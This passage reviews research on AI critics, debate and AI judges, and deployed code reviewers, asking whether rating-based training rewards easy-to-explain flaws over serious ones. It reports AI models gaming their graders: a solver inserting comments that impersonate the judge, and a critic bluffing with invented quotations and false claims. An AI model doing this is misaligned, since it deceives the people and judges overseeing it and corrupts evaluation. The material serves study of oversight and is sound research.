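The choice of raters makes a difference. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined cases where a person's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Among people shown a written explanation, 76.7% of those with no experience of AI switched to the AI's answer, compared with 51.1% of those with experience. Even when the AI was wrong, written explanations seemed to persuade the inexperienced group more than other kinds did. Experienced raters might therefore be less likely to accept a flaw that a critic has made up, but they might also dismiss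 more of the real flaws it finds.

All these experiments concern claims that are true or false, so they most directly predict that trained critics will report false flaws that sound convincing. They provide less direct evidence about legibility bias, by showing that people's acceptance of a claim depends on its presentation as well as its truth. How strongly the results apply to trained critics depends on how the ratings are collected. A contractor who knows about a planted bug is probably harder to mislead than a volunteer who reads one paragraph of advice.

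### Feedback people like and what it does for them

A critique can be true, clear and popular without being very useful. *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 885 college students training to be tutors. In each of seven short lessons, the students wrote what they would say to a pupil in a particular situation, such as after a mistake in mathematics. Some could ask GPT-3.5 Turbo for feedback, which explained what was wrong with their reply and offered a better version.

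Of the 332 students who rated the feedback, 312 (94%) called it helpful, 14 called it unhelpful and 6 called it incorrect. But students who used the feedback scored only about 0.1 standard deviations higher on a test at the end of the lesson than those who did not. After Thomas and colleagues adjusted for the kind of student who tends to ask for feedback, they found a statistically significant benefit in only two of the seven lessons, of 0.33 and 0.28 standard deviations. Merely offering the feedback had no significant effect on scores.

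Ratings this uniform do little to distinguish useful feedback from useless feedback. But the 94% comes from students who chose to ask for feedback and to rate it, so it probably overstates how popular the feedback was. The small gains also don't prove that the students were wrong to like it. Everyone in the study also received ordinary feedback that didn't come from a language model, which left less for the AI to add, and the samples for single lessons were small.

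A study of shopping advice shows more directly that people can approve of advice that doesn't benefit them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one chatbot on ratings given straight after a conversation, and another on ratings given after the rater had learnt something about how the purchase turned out. An AI model simulated the raters during training, but 200 people then tested the chatbots. Each person had to find a product that met a requirement, such as a television with a particular resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot.

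| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit to the buyer (from −1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers' regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit score is −1 for a product that fails the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price. People liked the two chatbots almost equally until they found out what they had bought. Among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction right after the conversation did not correlate significantly with the benefit score.

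People who rate critiques also do so immediately, and they seldom learn whether the website later sold a seat twice. The gap is likely to be smaller for critics, though, because a code rater can at least read the code, whereas the shoppers were misled about facts they could not check.

Less popular feedback isn't necessarily more useful. In a second experiment, Naveed and Fain had 198 people write two emails, get comments on their drafts from one of the same four versions of the model, and revise. People who worked with the most accurate version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for the mildly flattering one. An AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. The emails were simple, such as a complaint about noisy neighbours, and may have had few serious flaws for a franker critic to find.

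### The missing comparison

None of these experiments varied how easy a true criticism is to follow while keeping its importance the same. Goldberg and colleagues added padding but did not change the criticisms. The explanations made advice more convincing, but we can't tell from those experiments whether people understood the advice better or just found it more impressive. The programs in Wen and colleagues' study became harder to follow, but they were the work under review, not the critiques.

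The design of the padding trial would suit the missing experiment well. Researchers could write two descriptions of the same real flaw, one easy for raters to check and one hard, and repeat this for both minor and severe flaws. If ratings fell sharply for the harder description of a severe flaw, they would reward critics for leaving such flaws out. The training would still affect whether critics learned to omit these flaws or to explain them better.

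## Experiments with AI judges: being right and being convincing

Critics increasingly get their rewards from other models instead of from people, so the weaknesses of AI judges influence what critics learn. Researchers can also use a weak model as a stand-in for a person with limited time or skill, and check its every verdict on problems with known answers.

A Google DeepMind team explains the move to AI judges in a post with the same title as its paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Much of what people want from AI, such as maintainable code or good research, can't be tested automatically, and one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, too many for people to judge quickly. The team therefore expects today's models to supply the rewards for training the next generation. Some projects already score critiques automatically. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*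 (2026) describes a system that keeps a critique for training only if it leads a stronger model to a correct answer and passes a check for relevance and usefulness.

### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, the DeepMind researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answers were right. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, and the solver soon did better than that.

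In the simplest arrangement, the judge read only the solution. In the debate arrangement, the model being trained also played a critic and wrote a short critique of the solution before the judge decided. The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each solution. If a fraction r of them favoured the solver, the solver's reward was r and the critic's was 1 − r. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, not to set these rewards.

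Without a critic, the solver learnt to fool the judge by adding comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. It did this almost every time by 60% of the way through training. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and its verdicts became less reliable. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and then held steady instead of declining. A solver trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

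The critic was therefore useful, though many of its critiques were poor. It pointed out steps the solver had skipped and claims it had not justified, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex. These quibbles rarely won most of the eight verdicts, but they occasionally won some, and each verdict won earned the critic an eighth of the full reward.

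The critic was usually instructed to confirm correct solutions, and otherwise to explain the one error that changed the answer and leave out minor issues, but training overrode these instructions. Under 1 − r, a critic gets no reward for persuading the judge that a solution is correct, so it got more reward for quibbling than for being honest. This is not necessarily legibility bias, because a correct solution has no serious flaw for the critic to hide. The researchers do not report how often it quibbled about wrong solutions.

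Another experiment, which comes closer to the hypothesis, weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs, such as made-up quotations and false claims that the solver had misread the question. This fits the illustrative model of the ticket website, where the invented discount bug earned the most reward. Almost all of the critic's valid objections were about copying mistakes in the solution.

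A copying mistake is one of the easiest flaws to confirm, since the judge only has to compare two lines. The critic may have turned to such flaws because the weakened judge could follow little else. But copying mistakes can ruin a solution, and the researchers did not record which other flaws the critic could have reported. They based their account of its behaviour on a partly automated reading of the transcripts.

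### Knowing the verdict and getting it accepted

In the main experiments, the critic's reward stopped rising fairly early. To test whether the critic could improve further, the researchers froze the solver and trained only the critic, this time using the correct answers. They rewarded one version of the critic for correctly stating whether a solution was right, and the other when the judge reached the correct verdict after reading its critique.

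The first critic learnt to classify solutions reasonably well, including ones it had not seen in training. The second improved only slowly. Neither critic had an incentive to deceive the judge, since doing so would have lowered its reward. The difficulty was therefore in getting the judge to accept a true verdict.

The researchers did not determine the cause. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too resistant to changing them. They also warn that the two rewards are not directly comparable, and they did not analyse the critiques in detail.

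Noise alone could explain slow learning. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the judge is right 75% of the time after a useless critique and 80% after an excellent one. The critic would have to produce about 560 critiques of each kind before the difference in reward was twice its standard error. A critic rewarded for its own verdict has a much easier task, because its reward depends only on whether that verdict is right. Noise from the judge would slow the critic's learning without favouring one type of flaw over another.

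A stubborn judge could produce legibility bias if it changed its decision only when it could confirm an error immediately, because the critic would then get credit for obvious errors but not obscure ones. But the second critic also had a harder task because it had to explain its verdict, and Saunders and colleagues had already found that models can detect some flaws they fail to explain. Asking the second critic specific questions about the solutions that the first critic correctly identified as wrong would help separate these causes.

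### The price of a word limit

The debate arrangement worked only because the researchers limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. In early experiments without a limit, the judge favoured long critiques, so the critic wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every time. The solver's accuracy then collapsed.

The researchers acknowledge that the word limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. On the ticket website, a critic could report the misleading variable name in ten words, but it would struggle to explain the double sale in fifty because that flaw involves three files, two buyers and a missing safeguard. A limit that stops the critic from winning by length alone could therefore make it favour flaws that are quick to explain.

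Some serious errors can be explained within the 100-word limit on critiques. In one published example, the solver gave a minimum value that was possible only if a certain cubic equation had three positive roots. The critic correctly objected that the equation had only one real root, and the judge rejected the solution. The critique was well under the limit, although a reader would need to know some algebra to follow it.

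The researchers can tolerate bad critiques because they discard the critic after training and keep only the solver. In their post, they compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case regardless of guilt, and accept that it may lie as long as the solver improves. People who use a critic like CriticGPT read the critiques themselves, so a critic that bluffs fails them even if it helps train a good solver.

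### Judges that check and judges that defer

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) tested models without training them further. A proposer solved a programming-contest problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed with the solution and why. After both had argued, a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. In the comparison format, called consultancy, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic.

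The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", and averages the two. A judge therefore cannot score well by calling everything "correct". Adding a critic raised this score substantially for three of the five pairs of models.

| Critic and judge | Gain from adding a critic (points) | Judge did its own checking, without → with a critic | Critic endorsed a wrong solution | Critic rejected a right solution |
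|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 14.0 | 99% → 98% | 7.2% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 14.0 | 88% → 91% | 8.3% | 0.8% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 15.7 | 100% → 100% | 20.2% | 1.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 1.4 | 82% → 31% | 17.3% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | −0.2 | 67% → 53% | 13.0% | 10.7% |

The checking figures cover only cases where the judge's verdict was correct, while the last two columns show shares of all solutions. The last two gains are not statistically significant, and the first gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions.

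Where critics helped, they mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. With the Gemini models, the judge wrongly accepted 18.3% of all solutions in consultancy and 8.3% in debate. But the critics themselves endorsed between 22% and 53% of the wrong solutions.

The researchers had not trained these critics to please the judge, and the critics were free to agree or disagree. When a critic endorsed a wrong solution, it had usually adopted the proposer's interpretation of the problem and checked the solution against that. Critics can evidently miss many fatal errors for reasons unrelated to ratings.

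Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge also checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs where debate did not help, the judge did less checking of its own once it had a critic's opinion to read. (Another AI model made these assessments of the judges' behaviour, and no person checked them, but the drop for gpt-oss is too large to dismiss easily.)

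One programming problem asked for a tree of connected points whose branch sizes added up to a given total. The program being judged rejected totals smaller than the number of points, n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. With three points, for example, it would accept totals of 3 and 4, although the minimum is 5. Without the critic's objection, the judge reran the examples in the problem statement and approved the program. After reading the objection, it worked out the correct minimum for itself, made up a new test and rejected the program.

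In another case, a three-line program printed 4 instead of 1 when its input was 0. The critic pointed out that the program failed for that input, though the critic misstated the output. The judge wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for 0 and approved the program with 99% confidence.

The second error was very legible, but the critic got no credit for pointing it out. If a judge checks nothing, a critic has little reason to prefer flaws that are easy to check, and may do just as well with anything that sounds plausible. Legibility bias is more likely when the judge checks what it can and distrusts the rest, as a busy but conscientious human rater might.

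### Plausible explanations and persuasive wording

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how explanations influence 14 AI judges that can read both images and text. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer with an explanation, then decided whether the answer was right. For each answer, the researchers varied only the explanation.

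When wrong answers came without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of them on average. A plain explanation lowered this rate by 12.7 percentage points, step-by-step reasoning by 13.8 points, and arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques, including threats, by 12.5 points. Deliberate persuasion therefore had no more effect than a plain explanation.

The judges also became less likely to reject right answers. With a plain explanation, they rejected 12.6% of them instead of 23.3%. Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, d′, from its threshold for accepting an answer, c:

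d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ × [z(W) + z(R)]

W is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, and R is the share of right answers it rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. Using the averages, d′ is about 0.54 without an explanation and 0.61 with one, while c falls from −0.46 to −0.84. Cai and colleagues did the calculation for each judge and found much the same. With an explanation, the judges accepted answers more readily, but their ability to tell right from wrong did not clearly change.

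An explanation had this effect only if it fit the case. Generic text made the judges slightly more likely to reject answers. An explanation from a different question made them much more likely to reject answers, and raised the share of correct answers they rejected by 30.7 percentage points.

These explanations defended answers, whereas a critique attacks one, so the results may not apply to critics. If they do, a plausible explanation makes a judge more likely to accept a claimed flaw, whether or not the flaw is real. A critic that explained the double sale in terms the judge could not connect to the code might do worse than one that reported it without an explanation.

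Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without, although Luna became more accepting on a separate set of questions. Warning the judges to be conservative helped on average, but the effect varied: it raised one judge's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowered another's by 1 point.

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 14 older models mark incorrect mathematics solutions. Adding persuasive sentences, such as a claim that the marker had approved similar reasoning before, raised the scores by up to 8%. Larger models were not much harder to sway. The solutions already contained full reasoning, so the persuasive sentences had a small effect beyond that of an ordinary explanation.

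### Whether a rebuttal corrects the bias

Debate is supposed to protect against misleading arguments by letting the other side reply. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training models to win debates made judges' verdicts more accurate. More recent results on rebuttals are mixed.

When the DeepMind researchers let the solver reply to the critic, the weakened judge stayed more reliable, and the solver became almost as accurate as it had been with the ordinary judge and no reply. The reply did not help the ordinary judge. The critic kept bluffing much as before, and the solver responded with capital letters and accusations.

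In the May 2026 experiments, rebuttals made little difference. For the three pairs that benefited from debate, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. With the weakest judge, rebuttals changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and only 28 the other way, but the error rate barely changed. Explanations had a similar effect in Cai and colleagues' experiment, increasing acceptance without improving accuracy.

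In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested debate by having models write many solutions, critiques and rebuttals, then selecting the ones that did best with a judge. Rebuttals improved the selected solutions on programming problems and visual puzzles, but made them worse on formal proofs. Adding a critic generally helped, but selecting the critiques that most impressed the judge did not clearly help further. The experiment covered only 28 questions, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

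The group also noticed that critics often made several false claims before finding a real flaw, and by then the judge was less likely to believe them. A serious flaw may therefore earn less credit because of the false claims that came before it, even when the critic explains it well. The researchers had turned off the critics' private reasoning to save money, so the judge could see the critics working through their ideas.

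In the illustrative model, a rebuttal could change the bias without removing it. Suppose the programmer's reply halves the chance that a rater believes each bug report, from 0.6 to 0.3 for the invented discount bug and from 0.2 to 0.1 for the double sale. The reward for the invented bug falls from 2.8 to 0.4, and the reward for the double sale falls from 0.4 to −0.8. The programmer can hardly deny that the variable name is misleading, so the reward for that comment stays at 1.8. The critic now gets the highest reward for a comment that is true but trivial.

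A better judge could reverse this. If the programmer's reply doesn't identify any safeguard against the double sale, the judge may notice the omission and become more confident that the flaw is real. If the chance of belief rose to 0.4, the reward for reporting the double sale would be 2.8, well above that for the variable name. This only works if the judge can tell a good reply from an evasive one, and obfuscated arguments can prevent that.

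Even an excellent judge only hears rebuttals to claims that someone has made. If the critic leaves out the double sale, the programmer has no reason to bring it up. A second critic, rewarded for finding serious flaws that the first missed, would address this problem more directly, if the judge could recognise those flaws.

### How far AI judges resemble people

The DeepMind researchers caution that their judge and solver have similar designs and training, so a person overseeing a much more capable AI system might make quite different mistakes. An AI judge can read three files in seconds without getting bored, so it may find the double sale easier to check than a hurried contractor would. But a person would probably not be persuaded by a solution that includes the line "The judge is convinced", as one of the solver's did.

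AI judges also differ from one another. *RAudit* (2026) used two models to judge the same responses, testing how well five other models handled criticism of their reasoning. Replacing GPT-4o with the stricter GPT-5.2 as the judge changed the classification of three of the five, and greatly affected whether criticism seemed to help. A result from a single AI judge may therefore not hold for another model, let alone for people.

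Still, AI judges and people share at least one weakness. Explanations made AI judges more likely to accept wrong answers in Cai and colleagues' experiment, and had the same effect in several of the experiments on people. This makes it more plausible that a critic could get higher ratings from either by making claims that are easy to explain.

Most of these experiments don't ask the judge to choose between a serious flaw and a trivial one. The judge decides only whether an answer is right, so an error should count only if it changes the answer. The DeepMind researchers point out that this can make the judge's work harder, because a faulty argument can still end in the right answer. After confirming that a step is wrong, the judge may still have to solve the whole problem itself.

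## Code reviewers in use: comments acted on and bugs missed

Programmers have more reason than hired raters or AI judges to check criticism of their code, because they may have to fix the program if it fails. Many companies now run AI critics, usually called code reviewers, on every pull request (a set of proposed changes to a program, which someone normally has to approve). The companies can then record how people respond to each comment, and they often report the addressed rate, the share of comments after which the author changes the code.

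Changing code takes more effort than clicking a thumbs-up, so a comment that merely sounds good is less likely to raise the addressed rate than to raise an approval rating. But programmers rarely act on a warning they can't understand, and the rate doesn't account for flaws that the reviewer never mentioned. Many of the figures also come from companies reporting on their own products.

### OpenAI's reviewer

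According to Trębacz and colleagues, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the comments from OpenAI's reviewer, often with the help of the company's coding agent, Codex. More than 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

OpenAI chose to favour precision over recall, but users can tell the reviewer to report only the most critical and certain faults, to share as many findings as possible, or to do something in between. On the ticket website, the crash caused by an empty basket would qualify under the strictest instruction. The double sale does more damage but might not qualify, because the reviewer can't be certain of it without ruling out a safeguard in another file.

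OpenAI reduced this problem by letting the reviewer read all of a project's files and run code. With these abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. A reviewer that can simulate two buyers paying at the same time can confirm the double sale before reporting it and give the programmer a test that demonstrates it. Putting precision first therefore doesn't have to mean reporting trivial flaws.

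Programmers can still dismiss comments that are right. In a talk about the system, Trębacz described thinking a comment was wrong and discovering only after an hour's investigation that it was right. A programmer who gave up after ten minutes would have ignored the comment, lowering the addressed rate. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate the reviewer also found it hard to tell whether comments on other people's code were correct. This evidence is anecdotal, but it supports the assumption that skilled readers can fail to recognise a true claim.

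Trębacz suggested that data from daily use could help train future reviewers, but warned that relying on it might favour what OpenAI can measure over what matters. If the company rewarded critics for prompting code changes, a correct comment that takes an hour to confirm would usually go unrewarded, because most authors would not act on it.

Trębacz and colleagues give two more reasons for training this reviewer separately from the automatic checks used to train code-writing models. The training checks can use extra information about the task, whereas the reviewer has to infer what the programmer intended. A code-writing model trained to score well with the same reviewer that people use might also learn to write overly cautious or stylised code, which would make later reviews worse. Separation also helps with obscure flaws, because a training check doesn't have to convince a busy reader before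 it penalises code that might sell the same item twice.

Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on known issues, and it found a large share of the severe ones even with little computing time. But the known issues all came from an earlier reviewer's comments that people had confirmed, so the test excluded any flaw that the earlier reviewer did not mention or that people wrongly dismissed. More relevantly, Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer accepted pull requests later needed bug fixes, but they give no figures.

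### Atlassian's comment ranker

*RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes how Atlassian, which makes software for programming teams, uses people's past responses to decide which comments its AI code reviewer posts.

1. A language model writes candidate comments on a pull request.
2. A second language model removes comments that do not fit the code.
3. A small classifier, which Atlassian calls the comment ranker, predicts how likely each comment is to lead to a code change.
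4. The reviewer posts the comments that score above a threshold, which Atlassian chose by trying different values on users.

Atlassian trained the ranker on more than 53,000 earlier comments, each labelled by whether the code's author later changed the line it referred to. The ranker takes only the comment as input, not the code, so it can't check whether a claim is true and can only learn which kinds of comment tend to come before a change. Like the helpfulness score that Saunders and colleagues used, it predicts a yes/no outcome, so a flaw's severity affects the score only if it makes a "yes" more likely.

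Atlassian's ranker seems to work as intended. When the company extended its reviewer to all its internal projects, the addressed rate fell from about 40% to 33%, then recovered after the company retrained the ranker on a larger, more varied set of comments. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues put the rate at 38.7% for a week in July 2025, compared with 44.45% for comments written by people. They also asked programmers to rate comments thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but few did, which helps explain why companies prefer to count code changes.

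The label could be biased against comments about flaws that span several files. A programmer might fix the double sale by adding a lock in the file that takes the payment, without changing the commented line, and the training data would then record the comment as a failure. A comment that suggests renaming "total_price" avoids this problem because the renaming necessarily changes the commented line.

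As an invented example, suppose authors change the commented line after 60% of comments about names and 25% of warnings about timing faults. If the ranker learnt these rates but could not distinguish good timing warnings from bad ones, a 40% threshold would block every timing warning, however much damage the fault could do. Lowering the threshold to 25% would let them through, along with other kinds of comments that authors usually ignore.

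Results from Atlassian only partly support this worry. Goldman, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Types of Code Review Comments Do Developers Most Frequently Resolve?*, had a language model sort 4,000 of the reviewer's comments by type. Programmers acted on 43.3% of comments about readability, 41.9% of those about bugs, 36.2% of those about maintainability and 28.6% of those about design. The difference between readability and bugs is well within the margin of error, so programmers did not clearly prefer comments about names and formatting to reports of bugs.

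The low figure for design fits the hypothesis better. Goldman and colleagues suggest that such comments require deeper understanding and broader changes. Only the first of these is a matter of legibility, and a design problem is not necessarily a severe one. The ranker had presumably already removed the design comments that authors seemed least likely to act on, so without it the gap might have been wider. (The language model's sorting also agreed only moderately with people's.)

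Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?* presents the product as targeting the issues that programmers most often act on, so that people can concentrate on higher-level improvements. This division of labour makes sense if people do look for the flaws that the AI reviewer leaves out. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues found an average of 2.87 human comments on pull requests where the AI reviewer had commented, compared with 4.45 where it had not. People may have written fewer comments because the AI had already dealt with the small problems, or because they had become less thorough. The two groups may also have differed in other ways.

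Human reviewers mostly write about fairly minor matters. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) cites earlier studies in which about 75% of review comments concerned maintainability, broadly defined to include readability, naming and structure, rather than faults in what the program did. In Goldman and colleagues' sample from Atlassian, only 6.5% of human comments were about bugs, compared with 18.2% of the AI reviewer's. Readability accounted for 46.0% of the human comments and 33.2% of the AI's.

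Frequent comments about readability are poor evidence that training on ratings has distorted a critic. The critic may instead have learnt from human reviews what a review normally contains. Human reviewers may also write few comments about bugs because most changes contain few serious ones.

### Which comments lead to changes

Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, studied AI reviewers that anyone can add to a project on the code-hosting site GitHub. They collected more than 22,000 comments and analysed what happened after some 4,500 of them, from four tools. One language model decided whether a comment made a specific suggestion, and another compared the code before and after to see whether the author had followed it. The addressed rate was between 0.9% and 19.2%, depending on the tool, compared with 60% for people's comments in the same projects.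 (The tools relied on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so current ones may do much better.)

Authors acted on 23.2% of the AI suggestions that were mostly code, but on only 4.2% of those with no code. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because authors can copy and paste code with little effort. They also report that concise comments did better, but the association with length was weaker than the level they treat as meaningful. For the most popular tool, authors acted on 12.8% of suggestions when someone had requested the review and 6.8% when it ran automatically, perhaps because people pay more attention to advice they have asked for.

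If comments that include code are acted on more often because programmers can copy and paste it, the addressed rate rewards flaws that are easy to fix, which are not always the ones that are easy to understand. A programmer may understand the double sale but postpone fixing it because the fix requires redesigning how the site reserves seats. A critic trained on addressed rates could learn to omit such flaws even if every reader understood every comment. Clearer explanations would not correct this, although it would look much like legibility bias.

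One result from Sun and colleagues counts against the hypothesis. When they analysed human and AI comments together, comments about locks and simultaneous operations were more likely than average to lead to changes. The double sale is a fault of this kind. Comments about variable names were not among the ten strongest influences. But their example of a comment about locks recommends a standard coding pattern, so these problems may have been easy to fix once pointed out. Locks and simultaneous operations were also no longer among the ten strongest influences when they analysed the AI comments alone.

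Developers with no more than 124 earlier contributions to a project acted on 16% of the AI suggestions they received, while those with more than 1,013 acted on only 3.3%. Sun and colleagues conclude that AI reviews may be more helpful to newcomers, who probably make more mistakes that a tool can catch. Newcomers may also be less able to tell when a suggestion is wrong, or less willing to ignore it. Experienced developers may have worked on projects with worse tools, which could explain some of the gap.

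Newcomers received 29% of the AI suggestions but about half of those that led to changes. If developers trained a critic on this record, about half of its positive examples would come from the people who knew the code least. An expert on the ticket website might recognise the double sale from a brief warning, but experts would have less influence on what the critic learnt.

Sun and colleagues also describe a case where a conversation changed an experienced author's mind. A tool proposed checking that a data set kept its first and last timestamps after a program thinned it. The author objected that thinning drops points and that rounding would make an exact check fail. The tool then proposed a version that allowed for rounding, and the author adopted it. A reviewer that can answer objections may get credit for comments that people would at first reject, although it might also persuade them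 to accept false ones.

### What people notice is missing

Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in the summer of 2026 (*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 2026). About a thousand of them answered each question on problems with AI reviews. The most common complaint was that AI comments missed important issues, which 54% said happened at least half the time. Almost as many (53%) said comments were too long or complex that often, 42% complained of nitpicks and 35% of inaccurate comments.

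The first complaint is probably underreported, because developers can report only the omissions they know about. It also doesn't show whether the reviewers failed to find the issues or found them and left them out. Some developers may have been describing an unavoidable limit rather than a serious failing, since no reviewer catches everything.

The same survey found that 78% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and only 4% thought it had made them worse. This is compatible with AI missing important bugs, since a reviewer that catches half of them is still a great help. But a general question about satisfaction would not reveal the missed bugs, so training a critic on that kind of approval would do little to make it find them.

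People can also act on a comment that is wrong. One developer told Newman and colleagues that some AI comments made superficial sense but were mistaken, and that people introduced problems into their code by following them. The addressed rate counts each of these changes as a success. On the ticket website, a programmer who "fixed" the invented discount bug would raise the reviewer's score and might break a working discount.

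Developers who submit code they did not write may also find true comments harder to judge. In the survey, 49% of respondents who could compare said that developers were now unable to explain or justify their changes more often than before AI assistance, while 26% said this happened less often. OpenAI's reviewer had an addressed rate of 46% on pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% on those written by people. Developers' difficulty in judging comments may be one reason for the gap, but the reviewer's comments on Codex's code may also have been less accurate. Trębacz and colleagues regard the two rates as similar.

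Testing AI reviewers on known bugs can reveal omissions that nobody has noticed in daily use. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested several reviewers on 174 past pull requests in open-source Python projects, each of which had introduced a bug that someone later reported and fixed. Three language models judged the reviewers' comments. They called 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs, while the best reviewers found about a third. Some of Gemini's useful comments may have concerned other real bugs, so this doesn't prove that it reported only trivia.

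Human comments can also partly show what AI reviewers miss. Yang and colleagues gave three AI reviewers 446 pull requests that changed text files telling AI coding agents how to behave in a project. They then compared the AI reviewers' comments with 1,912 valid concerns that people had raised. The best AI reviewer mentioned only 3.9% of these concerns. The pull requests' authors had acted on 71% of the concerns that all three missed, compared with 55% of those that at least one caught.

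The AI reviewers evidently omitted some concerns that authors found important. But Yang and colleagues counted a concern as valid if the author acted on it, which raises both percentages. The files also contain instructions in ordinary prose, and people's concerns about them often depended on knowing what the project needed. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether AI reviewers omit obscure bugs in code.

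Reviewers in *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) also sometimes passed a patch even after naming a defect in it.

### Recall by severity at DoorDash

The food-delivery company DoorDash built a benchmark, DashBench, because it did not trust acceptance of comments as a measure of its own code reviewer. A reviewer can report a real flaw, report a false one, miss a real one, or correctly leave sound code without comment. Acceptance gives information only about the first two outcomes, because authors can't accept or reject a comment that was never made. Even for those two it is unreliable, since authors may reject a correct comment because they are in a hurry or the fix would change too much code.

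DashBench replays 105 past DoorDash pull requests, including some with many flaws, some with almost none, and some that caused problems the company later had to undo or repair. The engineers who wrote the code assessed the possible flaws, and DoorDash compared their answers with the original findings and an AI judge's verdicts. Where these disagreed, staff examined the evidence by hand and used the results to correct the judge. DoorDash reports that the engineers' feedback was valuable but often wrong, because they overlooked real flaws and accepted weak claims.

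This process produced 832 distinct real flaws. DoorDash gives each a weight by severity and calculates

weighted recall = total weight of the flaws found / total weight of all known flaws

The table shows the share of known flaws that each of four reviewers found. The first three use one model to look for suspicious places in the code and a second to investigate them. DoorDash's own reviewer searches with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and investigates with Claude Opus 4.8.

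| Severity (weight) | Known flaws | Kimi K2.6 and Claude Fable 5 | DoorDash's own reviewer | Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical (4) | 40 | 80.0% | 62.5% | 72.5% | 37.5% |
| High (2) | 136 | 77.9% | 50.0% | 46.3% | 55.9% |
| Medium (1) | 271 | 56.8% | 53.5% | 43.2% | 20.3% |
| Low (0.5) | 385 | 46.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 4.2% |
| **Weighted recall** | | 65.2% | 53.6% | 45.8% | 30.7% |

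DoorDash's reviewer found 25 of the 40 critical flaws, while GPT-5.5 found only 15. If critical and high-severity flaws are counted together, the two reviewers are almost equal, at 52.8% for DoorDash's and 51.7% for GPT-5.5. A company that looked only at the combined figure might choose GPT-5.5, which cost $0.75 per pull request instead of $3.91, without realising that it would miss more critical flaws.

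The weighted score can also mislead, because the weights reduce the reward for reporting many low-severity flaws but do not remove it. Low-severity flaws are so numerous that their total weight exceeds that of the critical ones (192.5 against 160). A reviewer that found every low-severity flaw and nothing else would score 21.5%, compared with 17.9% for one that found every critical flaw and nothing else.

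All four reviewers found a larger share of the critical flaws than of the low-severity ones. The contrast was especially strong for GPT-5.5, which reported more than a third of the critical flaws and hardly any of the low-severity ones. A critic that generally preferred trivial flaws to serious ones should show the opposite pattern, so the table is evidence against a simple form of the bias.

The pattern is less regular at higher severities. GPT-5.5 found 55.9% of the high-severity flaws but only 37.5% of the critical ones, as we would expect if the worst flaws were harder to find or explain. That gap is only about twice its standard error, so some of it may be due to chance. The other three reviewers found a larger share of critical flaws than of flaws at any other severity level.

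The claims that the reviewers themselves rated as minor were also the least reliable. For the three two-model reviewers, every finding rated critical was real, compared with 50% to 77% of those rated low. This is a little surprising if minor claims are safe to make, as in the illustrative model. But DashBench tests for findings that people can act on, so the judges may have rejected some minor comments as pointless rather than false.

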